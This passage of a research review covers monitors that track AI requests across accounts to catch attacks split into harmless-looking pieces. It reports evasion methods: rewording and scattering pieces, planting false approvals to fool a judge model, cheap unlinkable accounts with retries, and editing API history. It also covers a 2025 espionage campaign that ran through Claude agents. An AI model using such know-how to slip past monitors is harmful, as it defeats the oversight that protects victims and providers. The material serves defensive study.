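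Their defense is the clustering monitor from the first section. It scores how suspicious each request is, embeds the request, and adds it to the cluster of the most similar earlier requests from all accounts. It sends the request to a judge model if the request's own score is high, or if the k highest scores in the cluster's buffer are each above a minimum and add up to more than a threshold.

Suppose k is 4 and the threshold is 2. Four accounts each send one request that scores 0.55, and all four requests land in the same cluster. A standard monitor that blocks at 0.8 would allow them all. Here the scores add up to 2.2, so the fourth request goes to the judge along with the other three.

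The judge also receives a label showing which session each entry came from. It is instructed to give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse people merely for discussing security flaws. The scores determine only which entries the judge reads, so it can still conclude that requests from four strangers are unrelated.

Clusters make the system fast enough for live traffic because it compares each request only with the cluster centres. If a million earlier conversations formed 5,000 clusters, each request would need 5,000 comparisons. A simple search for the nearest conversations would need a million, and regrouping all the conversations for each request would take time proportional to the square of their number. The judge is the slow step, but the system rarely needs it.

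### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers hid 50 distributed attacks among records of agents that wrote software or browsed the web. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if at least one of its harmful requests was refused.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
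|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Both monitors used the same language model and safety instructions, so the improvement comes from the clustering and the second review. In the larger traffic, catching 85% of campaigns with the standard monitor would disrupt more than twice as many honest conversations as with the clustering monitor.

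Clustering also caught attacks sooner. At the 85% setting, it allowed 25.4 harmful steps before detection in the slowest cases (the 99th percentile), which can still be most of an attack. A standard monitor that caught only 68.3% allowed 37.2 steps at the same percentile.

The false positive rates are still high for a large service. In a test with 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means that about 400 included a wrongful refusal. The same rate would affect 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The harmless traffic in the test was mostly ordinary programming and browsing. A fairer test would include security engineers who examine suspicious files, because their requests are harmless but resemble these attacks.

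### Why more traffic makes the search harder

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that clustering loses some of its advantage as harmless traffic grows. The table can't show how much, because the tests at 10 and 100 harmless conversations used different false positive rates. But there is good reason to expect a loss, because a clustering monitor has to find a few related requests among everyone's, and each new user adds more requests that might be confused with them. A standard monitor scores each conversation separately, so at a fixed threshold its recall and false positive rate don't depend on how many other people use the service.

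Suppose an attack sends five requests to a cluster that attracts one in 1,000 harmless conversations. With 2,720 harmless conversations, the cluster contains about three of them, and the attack stands out. With 27,200 it contains 27, and with ten million it contains 10,000. If 5% of those look as suspicious as the attack, the judge, which can review only a few requests, has 500 harmless candidates alongside the attacker's five. The defender also has to raise the threshold for review, or this cluster would trigger it constantly. Narrower clusters would exclude more harmless requests, but the attack would be more likely to be split across several clusters.

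*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how serious this can become with a different attack, in which groups of accounts collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. These accounts share a subject instead of dividing up a task, which should make them easier to group. Khilar mixed 50 such accounts into weeks of real chat logs and searched for them using only the content of the requests.

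Ordinary users also form groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and one company's employees may all use the same template. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated accounts will always find some, so it can recognise a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of honest users that week. Khilar proves a limit for the worst case. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, then any monitor that raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks satisfies:

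chance of catching the campaign ≤ α/π

For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten and the company tolerates a false alarm in one week out of 100, it can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. This is the problem of matched controls again, this time for groups of users instead of single requests. In practice, when ten honest accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model, Khilar's three detectors flagged them in 87% to 100% of weeks.

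The detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm in about 2%. Padding half of each account's requests with real users' questions completely defeated two of the three detectors. The third still caught the padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks. It checks only whether the accounts depart from normal in the same direction, not how far each one departs. Padding makes each departure smaller but leaves its direction much the same.

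In these tests, however, the attacker controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably with an acceptable number of false alarms. In one experiment, as the attackers' share fell from 20% to 0.5%, a detector went from catching every campaign to catching none, yet the attackers' accounts, taken together, would still have scored above its threshold. The detector failed because it no longer picked out the right accounts to combine. An attacker with fifty accounts among a million users would control 0.005% of them.

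Other evidence about who owns the accounts can make this search much easier. When Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a company might identify from payment records, it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. That result is optimistic because it assumes the company knows how many accounts to look for.

### Two months of attacks on the clustering monitor

Simulated attackers who don't react are a poor substitute for determined ones, so Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. The six had full access and could see the suspicion scores and the cluster of each request, open new sessions and accounts, and clear the monitor's memory, which a real attacker could not do. They made over 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

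They found two weaknesses in the way the monitor used its memory:

- **Attacks could scatter.** Renaming files or describing a task in different words changed the embedding enough to send related requests to neighbouring clusters. No single cluster then collected enough evidence, which delayed the review.
- **Old suspicions lingered.** Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's buffer for too long and kept counting against later users, which raised the false positive rate.

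To deal with scattering, the researchers changed the monitor to gather evidence from several related clusters instead of only the nearest. To reduce false positives, they removed duplicates from each buffer and passed only the most suspicious entries to the judge. These changes partly conflict, because searching more clusters also brings in more requests from honest users.

The testers also tried ordinary jailbreaks, in which one session contains the whole harmful request under a harmless pretext. The designers had not built the monitor for these and were surprised that its memory helped. People rarely get a jailbreak right the first time, so the testers kept sending variations of the same text, often from new accounts. The variations ended up close together, so the judge could read several at once. The more related activity there was in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged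 a harmful request. More activity within the same conversation also raised the flagging rate, but only until the conversation was a few thousand words long.

This advantage disappears if the attacker practises on another model and sends the monitored service only the final version.

The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the testers split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which they planted false approvals in the text to mislead the judge. The 116 misses show that a judge that reads attackers' text is itself a target. Brown and colleagues give no comparable figure for the repaired monitor against distributed attacks, which it was built to catch. The testers were also among the paper's authors. The exercise is good evidence that sustained attack improves such a monitor, but it doesn't establish how often a new attacker would evade the improved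 version. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### Matching requests without account data

The clustering monitor relies on an embedding that places texts on similar topics close together. If a harmful plan needs one answer about wiring and another about chemicals, an ordinary embedding will place the two questions far apart. *TwinGate* trains an embedding to place them together because they belong to the same kind of plan. It uses no names, addresses or session labels, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker.

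The system has two encoders, which are small networks that turn text into embeddings. One is an existing network that the researchers left unchanged, and it represents what a request literally says. They trained the other to represent what a request might be for. Its training data contained thousands of harmful goals, each with the pieces into which language models had split it. For the embedding zᵢ of each harmful text, the training minimised:

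Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) × Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

Here P is the set of other texts that belong to the same goal, p runs over that set, j runs over all the other texts in the training batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when zᵢ is close to the texts in P and far from everything else. Harmless texts appear only in the lower sum, so the training pushes them away from harmful ones but never pulls them towards each other. A version that also pulled harmless texts together performed far worse. Including the original harmful request with its pieces also helped. Each piece has something in common with that request, even when two pieces have little in common with each other.

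When a new request arrives, the system compares it with the whole stored history:

1. If the unchanged encoder finds an earlier request that says nearly the same thing, the new request gets the same decision as the earlier one.
2. Otherwise, if the trained encoder finds an earlier request that seems to serve the same harmful goal, the system blocks the new one.
3. If neither encoder finds a match, the system allows it.

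The inherited decisions protect honest users who repeat themselves or ask popular questions. Without them, a thousand people asking the same harmless question would form a dense group in the trained encoder's embedding, and the system might treat them as one attacker.

The first piece of a new attack will normally pass, since there is nothing to match it with. One match is enough to block the next piece. The researchers also tried requiring two or three matches, always with a false positive rate below 0.2% of requests.

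| Matches required | Harmful plans caught | Average position of the first blocked piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Requiring more matches before blocking lowered recall, although waiting for more evidence normally makes a monitor more accurate. The drop probably occurred because many plans have too few pieces to supply the extra matches. When the monitor requires only one match, an attacker whose plan it catches gets between one and two answers before the first block.

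### How far the TwinGate results go

The researchers set aside about a tenth of their 3.62 million requests for the final tests and fed them to the system as one stream, with the pieces of each plan scattered among other people's requests. No harmful goal appeared in both the training and test data. The same three models had split the harmful and the harmless tasks, so the encoder couldn't tell them apart by one model's writing style. *TwinGate* caught more than 76% of harmful plans while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The sequential monitor by Yueh-Han Chen's group reached similar recall only by blocking more than 10% of harmless requests, because it was designed to follow one conversation and here it was given a window of requests from unrelated people.

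If the system wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, about 18% of users who send 100 harmless requests will have at least one blocked. The harmless requests tested also came from general collections of instructions and chats, without matched controls. Since the system has only the text, it must treat an honest question the same way as an identical question from an attacker.

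On four graphics cards, the design handled over 1,700 requests per second, about ten times as many as larger safety classifiers on the same hardware. One card could hold the embeddings of six million requests, but at 1,000 requests per second that is only 100 minutes of traffic, and an attacker could wait longer than that between pieces of an attack. The researchers therefore merged similar old requests into single entries. Storing a quarter as many entries as there were requests hardly reduced performance, even with the pieces spaced as far apart as possible. A month of traffic at that rate would still require about 650 million entries, or over a hundred cards for each encoder's history. A large provider could afford that, but it would also have to justify keeping a record of everyone's requests for so long.

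The researchers then tested attackers who knew how the system worked. All of them used CKA-Agent, a program that splits a harmful task into pieces, reads the answers and tries other pieces when some fail.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CKA-Agent with no defense | 99% |
| CKA-Agent against TwinGate | 9% |
| With every piece reworded by another model | 16% |
| With text added to move each piece away from blocked ones, using a copy of the trained encoder | 18% |

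The success rate of 9% is lower than the recall of about 77% would suggest, because CKA-Agent makes many failed attempts and the system stores those too, so each failure makes the next piece easier to match. More attempts did not raise the success rate in any of the tests. Hiding a piece inside harmless text succeeded at most 10% of the time. The researchers also tried to make the system block honest users by planting altered copies of their future questions, but the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%.

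These are strong results against an attacker who rewords each piece. They are weaker evidence about one who changes the plan, or who runs CKA-Agent on another model first and so gives the system no failed attempts to store. Performance fell only slightly on pieces from a splitting model left out of training, but that model used the same CKA-Agent program and belonged to the same family as one of the models in the training data.

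The paper also derives a limit on how many pieces can avoid detection. Any two of them must be at least an angle r apart in the trained encoder's embedding, while all useful pieces must lie within an angle R of the harmful goal. In a space of d dimensions, this leaves room for at most:

n ≤ (2R/r)^d

This limit gives little protection when d is large. If R is 0.3, r is 0.2 and d is 10, it allows up to 59,049 pieces, and an attack may need only three. The limit also depends on every useful piece lying close to the goal. The trained encoder can place pieces close to the goal for the kinds of plan it has learned, but an attacker can look for other kinds.

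An attacker can also exploit inherited decisions. Once the system has allowed a question from honest users, it allows nearly the same question from anyone who asks later. An attacker who builds his plan from common questions could collect the answers without the trained encoder ever examining his questions. The tests with harmless text did not cover this, because they wrapped unusual pieces in ordinary material instead of using ordinary pieces. Sun and colleagues later tested attacks built from common requests, and neither an adapted TwinGate nor an adapted clustering monitor could stop them without blocking too many honest users.

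## What if accounts cannot be linked and every block teaches the attacker something?

*TwinGate* avoided having to link accounts by ignoring them. Four months later, in August 2026, its lead author published a far more pessimistic result with other colleagues. Sun and colleagues studied an attacker who asks only for things that honest users also ask for, sends each request from an account that the service can't connect to the others, and retries after a refusal. They proved that for any monitor that relies on the traffic alone and may refuse only a small share of the matched controls, this attacker's success rate approaches 100% as retries increase.

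### Two situations with the same traffic

Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces, and three accounts each ask for a different one. In one case, a single attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers on his own computer. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who each need one piece for an ordinary project. The requests have the same wording, order, timing and account details in both cases.

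A monitor has to act the same way in both worlds. It receives the same first request in each, so it makes the same first decision, assuming it also draws the same random numbers if it uses any. It then has the same history in both worlds when the second request arrives, so its second decision is also the same in both, and so is its third. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in one world and nothing bad happens in the other. If it refuses one, it stops an attacker in one world and turns away an honest stranger in the other.

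Neither more computation nor a better language model can fix this failure, though a better model might fix many of those in earlier sections. Embeddings, suspicion scores and the model's draft answers all come from the same requests, so they too are the same in both worlds. Sun and colleagues show that this holds even for a monitor that keeps retraining itself on the traffic.

The argument only rules out certainty, so a monitor could still act on probabilities. If strangers hardly ever ask for A, B and C within the same hour, a service that receives all three requests in an hour has good reason to suspect one attacker. To calculate success rates, Sun and colleagues need a stronger assumption called *role exchangeability*, which means that, given everything the monitor has observed, the attacker's request for a piece is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece. How well their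 result applies in practice depends on how closely a real attacker can meet this assumption.

### The cost of stopping a single attempt

The analysis gives the defender every other advantage. The monitor remembers all earlier requests, knows which accounts the service can link, has unlimited computing power, and knows exactly which piece each request would supply. The attacker fixes his plan in advance and asks for each piece once. Under role exchangeability, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is:

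attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched controls that the monitor refuses during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. Each task adds to D the number of matched controls for whichever of its pieces has the fewest.

Suppose there is only one task, and honest users send 50 requests for A, 20 for B and four for C. The attacker needs all three pieces, so the monitor can stop him by refusing C to everyone. This also refuses four honest requests, so D is 4. If the service allows only one wrongful refusal per campaign on average, the monitor can refuse C in only a quarter of campaigns, and the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

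The best rule for many tasks works the same way. The monitor picks the least requested piece of each task and, with probability B/D, refuses all of those pieces to everyone for the whole campaign. This rule doesn't use the history. If the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from honest ones, a stateful monitor can do no better than a stateless filter that recognises the pieces.

The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot get the pieces elsewhere and that the tasks share no pieces. Shared pieces help the defender, because one refusal can count against several tasks.

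Sun and colleagues' experiment, described below, has 91 tasks and 11,393 matched controls, and D is 1,998. Stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the matched controls. If refusals are capped at 1% of the controls, or about 114, the attacks succeed 94.3% of the time. When the researchers let tasks share 80% of their pieces, stopping every attack still meant refusing 13.4% of the controls.

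### Familiar users and repeated attempts

Memory becomes useful again if the monitor can recognise honest users. A company's developers might ask for the same function every week from the same account, while the attacker uses a new one. A monitor can then refuse the first request for a chosen piece from any unfamiliar source and allow the later ones. In the most favorable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, all the honest requests for a piece come from one stable group. The monitor then stops every attack that makes only one attempt, and wrongly refuses about one request per task, or 0.8% of the matched controls. Without recognisable groups, the same protection requires wrongly refusing 17.5% of them.

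An attacker who can try again does much better. The lowest success rate is then:

attack success = max(0, 1 − b / (d × (R − (R − 1) × b)))

- b is the share of matched-control requests that the monitor refuses, with each retry counting as a separate request.
- R is the largest number of attempts that anyone makes at one piece.
- d is the share of honest users' original requests, leaving out retries, that the monitor would have to refuse on every attempt in order to stop all the attacks.

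With R = 1, this reduces to 1 − b/d, the earlier formula with shares in place of counts. With R = 16, the monitor has to refuse the attacker sixteen times in a row. It can't distinguish the attacker from an honest user who keeps trying, so it refuses that user sixteen times too and uses up its allowance of wrongful refusals almost sixteen times as fast. The formula assumes that attackers and honest users retry in the same way, so the monitor can't use persistence to identify attackers.

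If d = 0.0506 and the cap is 1%, the success rate with one attempt is 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or 80.2%. With sixteen attempts, the inner bracket is 16 − 15 × 0.01 = 15.85. Multiplying that by 0.0506 gives 0.802, so the success rate is 1 − 0.01/0.802, or 98.75%.

This value of d is a middle case. Sun and colleagues simulated 800 random ways of spreading honest requests over accounts, and the median success rates were 80.2% and 98.75%. With one attempt, the rate ranged from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th, so it depends heavily on how familiar the honest users are. The simulated monitor refused unfamiliar sources. The researchers found that a monitor can do better by using the history more fully when honest users return, so these medians are not a proven minimum for every monitor.

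The table applies the formula to all three cases, with 1% of matched-control requests refused.

| Attempts per piece | Every honest request comes from an unfamiliar account (d = 0.175) | Middle case (d = 0.0506) | Honest users come in stable groups (d = 0.008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 90.1% | 37% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 98.75% | 92% |

The rise from top to bottom depends on how the service counts its mistakes. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts an honest request as one mistake, and only if the monitor refuses every attempt at it. If f is the share of honest requests that never get through, attack success is max(0, 1 − f/d) for any R. With f capped at 1%, attack success after sixteen attempts is still 80.2% in the middle case and 0% in the favorable case.

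By this count, the favorable case remains favorable even with retries. A company might prefer it, since 99% of honest requests would still succeed. But the other 1% would fail sixteen times in a row, and in the middle case about 14% of all matched-control requests would end in a refusal. The result also depends on a firm limit on attempts, which a service can't enforce against someone who keeps opening new accounts.

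### Building the 91 tasks

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues needed harmful tasks that an attacker could complete only by splitting them. They began with 500 invented programming tasks, each with an unauthorized purpose, and ran all the code in an isolated environment. They used nine tasks to develop the method and checked the other 491. Two commercial models had to refuse the whole task. A local model with its refusals removed had to fail to complete the task on its own, then split it into requests for separate functions. The protected service had to answer each request, and the assembled program had to pass its tests.

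Of the 491 tasks, 262 passed, so all the success rates below are for attacks that already work without a monitor. For nearly half of the tasks, splitting failed even with no monitor, because some of the code didn't work or didn't fit together.

Language models wrote the matched controls by rewriting each attack request for innocent settings, varying the language, organisation and tone. The researchers kept a rewritten request only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. They then kept the 91 tasks in which every piece had at least ten matched controls. These tasks have 365 pieces in total, or about four each.

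In the main tests, the researchers also rotated the roles over 64 rounds. In each round, they chose one request for each piece to be the attacker's and treated the rest as honest, without changing any text. A monitor therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising the attacker's style. Because the experiment builds in role exchangeability, it can show how monitors perform when that assumption holds, but not how often it holds in real traffic.

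### Ten policies under two caps

The researchers compared ten policies, including no defense. They tuned each policy's threshold on a separate set of tasks so that the policy refused at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of unrelated requests from ordinary users. The table shows attack success with one attempt per piece, first on tasks from the same collection and then on 11 new families of tasks. Brackets show the percentage of matched controls refused.

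| Policy | Same collection | New families |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Word-pattern classifier, stateless | 94.6% (1.3%) | 100% (0%) |
| Granite Guardian, stateless | 100% (0%) | 99.0% (0.3%) |
| *TwinGate*, adapted | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Cumulative monitor | 97.6% (0.6%) | 2.5% (64.7%) |
| Judge with descriptions of known harmful tasks | 94.4% (1.4%) | 48.6% (19.0%) |
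| Judge reading a neutral log of functions requested | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Matching against a list of known pieces | 93.9% (1.4%) | 83.5% (4.6%) |
| Ledger with perfect recognition | 0% (22.3%) | 0% (25.5%) |

On the first set of tasks, the cumulative monitor, which follows the sequential design of Yueh-Han Chen's group, did best among the monitors that stayed within both caps, but it stopped only 2.4% of attacks. On the new families, it stopped nearly all attacks but also refused almost two-thirds of the matched controls. For several other monitors, including the adapted *TwinGate* and clustering monitor, tuning found no useful threshold within the caps, so they blocked nothing.

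Poor tuning doesn't explain all of this. Even when the researchers chose thresholds directly on the new families, which no real defender could do, the best monitor let 96.3% of attacks through at 1% denial and 60.3% at 10%. Across 1,381 settings, the monitors typically refused the attacker's requests about 1.03 times as often as the matched controls' requests. The cumulative monitor had a higher median ratio of 1.6, but never within both caps.

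The ledger is the most informative policy because it doesn't have to interpret language. The researchers gave it the exact function each request would supply. It records every function the service has supplied to any user and refuses any request that would complete a harmful task. It stopped all the attacks, but it also refused 22.3% of the matched controls because it treated strangers' requests as parts of one plan. When it kept a separate record for each account and the attacker used a new account for every piece, it refused no requests and so stopped no attacks. With information about who would combine the answers, a monitor could have stopped every attack without refusing any honest requests.

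The comparison is less informative about the monitors that use language models. To save money, Sun and colleagues used the same small 2-billion-parameter model in all four and limited its input to 400 characters per request. In 2,488 of 2,491 matched controls, the opening background passage was longer than that, so the model never received the request itself. In a follow-up check with the background removed, the clustering monitor's judge gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests.

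The adapted *TwinGate* had a similar problem, since it read only about 4% to 5% of a typical request. After the researchers fixed this, it distinguished pieces of the harmful tasks from ordinary traffic fairly well, but not from matched controls. It still blocked nothing within the caps.

These results are weak evidence about the clustering monitor and *TwinGate* as their designers built them. A larger model would probably help, but perhaps not enough. When Sun and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter model to judge whether small sets of requests completed a harmful task, its AUC was 0.76, and catching every harmful set meant flagging 48.3% of the other sets. The ledger's results don't depend on any language model, so they support the paper's argument better than the other results in the table.

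### What the attacker learns from a refusal

Retries helped attackers against real monitors because a monitor that recognised one version of a request often missed the next, which is a simpler reason than the one in the formula. In a test without retries, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to 8.75% and the list of known pieces held it to zero, averaged over the settings that met the caps. One retry with different wording raised the rates to 98.75% and 98.88%. The monitors had probably learned the wording of the original requests, which the attacker could change.

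A refusal also helps the attacker choose what to do next, much as refusals revealed the similarity threshold of image defenses. Sun and colleagues simulated this in 3,072 settings. In each, the attacker could present a request in different ways, each with its own chance of getting through. An attacker with a fixed plan had a median success rate of 47.2%. One who didn't know how the monitor worked, and learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked his requests, reached 99.4%. An attacker who knew all the chances in advance reached 99.8%.

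Even an attacker who learns nothing from being blocked can improve his chances by retrying. If an attack needs three pieces and each request has an independent 30% chance of passing, the attacker gets all three on the first try 2.7% of the time. With five attempts per piece he succeeds 58% of the time, and with ten, 92%.

The defender learns less from each refusal than the attacker does, because the service doesn't find out whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user. The monitor has no equivalent of the email recipients who correct a spam filter's mistakes.

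The simulation behind the 99.4% figure makes a strong simplification by assuming that earlier attempts don't change a request's chance of passing. A real stateful monitor can store the requests it blocks and block later ones more readily. Learning also added little in the tests on new task families, because opening new accounts already gave the attacker nearly all the available advantage. A plan he had learned elsewhere changed his success rate in only four of 720 comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point.

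### Why other monitors did better

Earlier in 2026, tests of *TwinGate* and of the clustering monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had shown clear benefits from memory across accounts. Both results are compatible with Sun's, because the tests required different things of the monitors.

| | Brown and colleagues | *TwinGate* | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate traffic | programming and web browsing | general instructions and chats | requests for the same functions, plus ordinary chats |
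| False positives | about 1.5% to 4.3% of conversations | under 0.2% of requests | caps of 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of other requests |
| The monitor succeeds if | it refuses any one harmful request | it refuses any one piece | the attacker never gets every piece |
| Length of an attack | often dozens of agent steps | a few questions | about four requests |

Detection probably depends most on what legitimate users ask for. In Sun's experiment, five of the eight scoring methods distinguished the pieces of harmful tasks from ordinary traffic, with an AUC of at least 0.969. Those five failed when honest users asked for the same pieces.

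Brown's attackers also left evidence that Sun's did not. In the sample transcripts, a supervisor sends several agents to examine the same file, each with a different tool. Unrelated users rarely submit the same unusual file on the same afternoon, so the shared file suggests that the accounts belong together. The functions in Sun's tasks needn't mention a common target. A careful attacker can remove some of the evidence found in Brown's case by renaming files and changing vocabulary, as Brown's testers did.

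Counting an attack as caught after one refusal is reasonable if the refusal leads the company to investigate, but it overstates the protection if the attacker can ask again. Repeated attempts helped expose attackers in the tests of both earlier monitors. But in Sun's experiment, the retries resembled requests that honest users were sending, so a monitor that treated them as suspicious would have refused the honest users too.

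Stateful monitoring can therefore work against a long campaign whose parts have something unusual in common, even if they come from different accounts. It is much less likely to work against a short attack made up of popular requests. An attacker who plans everything in advance will prefer the short attack when the task allows it, but Sun's experiment doesn't show how many harmful tasks allow it.

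### How common are matched requests?

Nobody has measured how many honest users want the pieces of real attacks. Sun and colleagues say this can't be measured from public chat logs, because the logs don't show who combines which answers. They also kept only tasks for which they could produce at least ten matched controls per piece, which favored the attacker.

The number of matched controls per attack request makes a large difference. With about 12, every monitor that met the caps on the new families let through at least 99.4% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With one, the cumulative monitor let through 39.8% of attacks on the first attempt and 84.2% by the fifth.

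Even one rare piece helps the defender, because the service can stop a task by refusing only the piece that honest users request least. If almost none of them ask for that piece, refusing it to everyone does them little harm. The attacker would then have to divide the task another way or supply the piece himself.

A company might also care more about its total number of wrongful refusals than about the share of matched controls it refuses. In one of Sun's tests, only 0.061% of honest requests asked for a piece of a harmful task, so the perfect ledger would stop every attack by refusing about 155 of every million honest requests. Sun and colleagues object that this figure understates the burden on legitimate users, because it depends on how much unrelated traffic the service has. The refusals would also fall on a small group, and a quarter of the people with a legitimate need for those functions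 would be turned away. A company might accept that for the most dangerous subjects. But the ledger has perfect recognition, and the real monitors in the experiment were far less accurate.

### How free are new accounts?

The retry result also assumes that the attacker has a supply of accounts the service can't link. Such accounts are cheap where a platform checks only a phone number. According to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), a throwaway number for receiving a verification code typically costs less than 30 US cents. An attack with four pieces and sixteen attempts at each would use at most 64 accounts, so the numbers would cost less than $20. The University of Cambridge, which runs a public index of these prices, reports that they are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are expensive there and the rules require photo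 ID.

Keeping the accounts unconnected is harder than buying them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), companies that resold access to its models ran many of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned in the previous section. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time, replacing each one that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic nevertheless traced the campaigns to three AI laboratories, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

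The links between accounts in that case came from outside the text of the requests. The two-worlds argument allows the monitor to use account data and timing but assumes that the attacker left no useful trace in them. These attackers left several, but they also sent more than 16 million requests, an average of nearly 700 per account. Someone who sends four requests leaves far less to compare, and Anthropic can report only the campaigns whose accounts it managed to link.

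Partial linking may not be enough either. Suppose an attack uses four accounts, and the service has an independent 50% chance of linking each of the other three to the first. It will link all four only one time in eight, so a monitor that waits for every piece of the attack would miss seven in eight such attacks. A monitor that acts on two or three related pieces would catch more of them, but would also stop more honest users whose projects overlap.

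A service can instead make new identities harder to obtain. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check applies to a few uses of the service and requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Obtaining 64 such identities would be much harder for an attacker than obtaining 64 phone numbers, but he needs only four if his requests pass on the first attempt.

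## How do AI companies use history, and what does it cost attackers and users?

Identity checks are one of several ways AI companies look for attackers whose requests seem ordinary. The companies work in two stages. First, automated classifiers check traffic as it arrives and can block an answer before the user receives it. Later, other systems and human investigators search stored conversations for patterns, and the company may close accounts days or weeks after the model has answered. Most of the companies' published successes in using conversation history come from the second stage.

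### Blocking answers and finding attackers

A classifier that blocks answers can read earlier turns of a conversation even if the company stores nothing. Software that uses a model through an *API*, the interface for other programs, often sends those turns along with each new message. But an attacker can rewrite this history, because the customer's software supplies it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such edits as a common way to make the company's model, Claude, reveal its private reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making them.

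A company can connect separate sessions only if it keeps them. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions, and reports that the company uses both automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic's Clio, a tool it described in 2024, groups stored conversations by content. Periodic regrouping is too slow for the live monitoring that Brown and colleagues wanted, but investigators looking for accounts to close can wait.

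Some misuse is hard to recognise without looking at history across conversations. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that an app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and was using Claude to play many of their supposedly human members. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these fake members talked with at least 25,000 real people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it revealed that the apps promised human partners and charged for messages.

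In another publication, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The figure doesn't measure how many attackers the company missed or how many bans were mistakes.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much an attacker can do before investigators catch up. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

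Human operators chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. The software tracked the attack and combined the results from many sessions, so the operators did not need to reveal the purpose to any agent. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while the operators mainly approved the major steps.

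Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says the sustained activity eventually exposed it. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Over the ten days after detection, investigators traced the extent of the operation, closed accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organisations.

By then the group had broken into a handful of the targets. Claude had collected passwords, searched internal databases and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams. Closing the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but it couldn't recover the data or remove the intruders from the victims' networks. Claude's errors probably hindered the group too, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its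 results.

Brown and colleagues describe the detection as combining evidence from separate sessions after the fact. Anthropic did not explain how it connected the sessions. The group was easier to detect than many attackers would be, because it sent several requests per second, a rate no human customer could sustain for long.

### How long the companies keep conversations

After this case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began to develop new ways of investigating distributed ones. In June 2026 it also began to require 30 days of data storage for anyone using its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Until then, many business customers had *zero data retention*, which means that the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the change was made because some attacks become visible only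 across many requests. Its examples include state-sponsored espionage and an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

Thirty days was already a common retention period for business customers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets that period for ordinary use of the API, and OpenAI keeps its API logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days. Consumers have different terms, which Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out for Claude.

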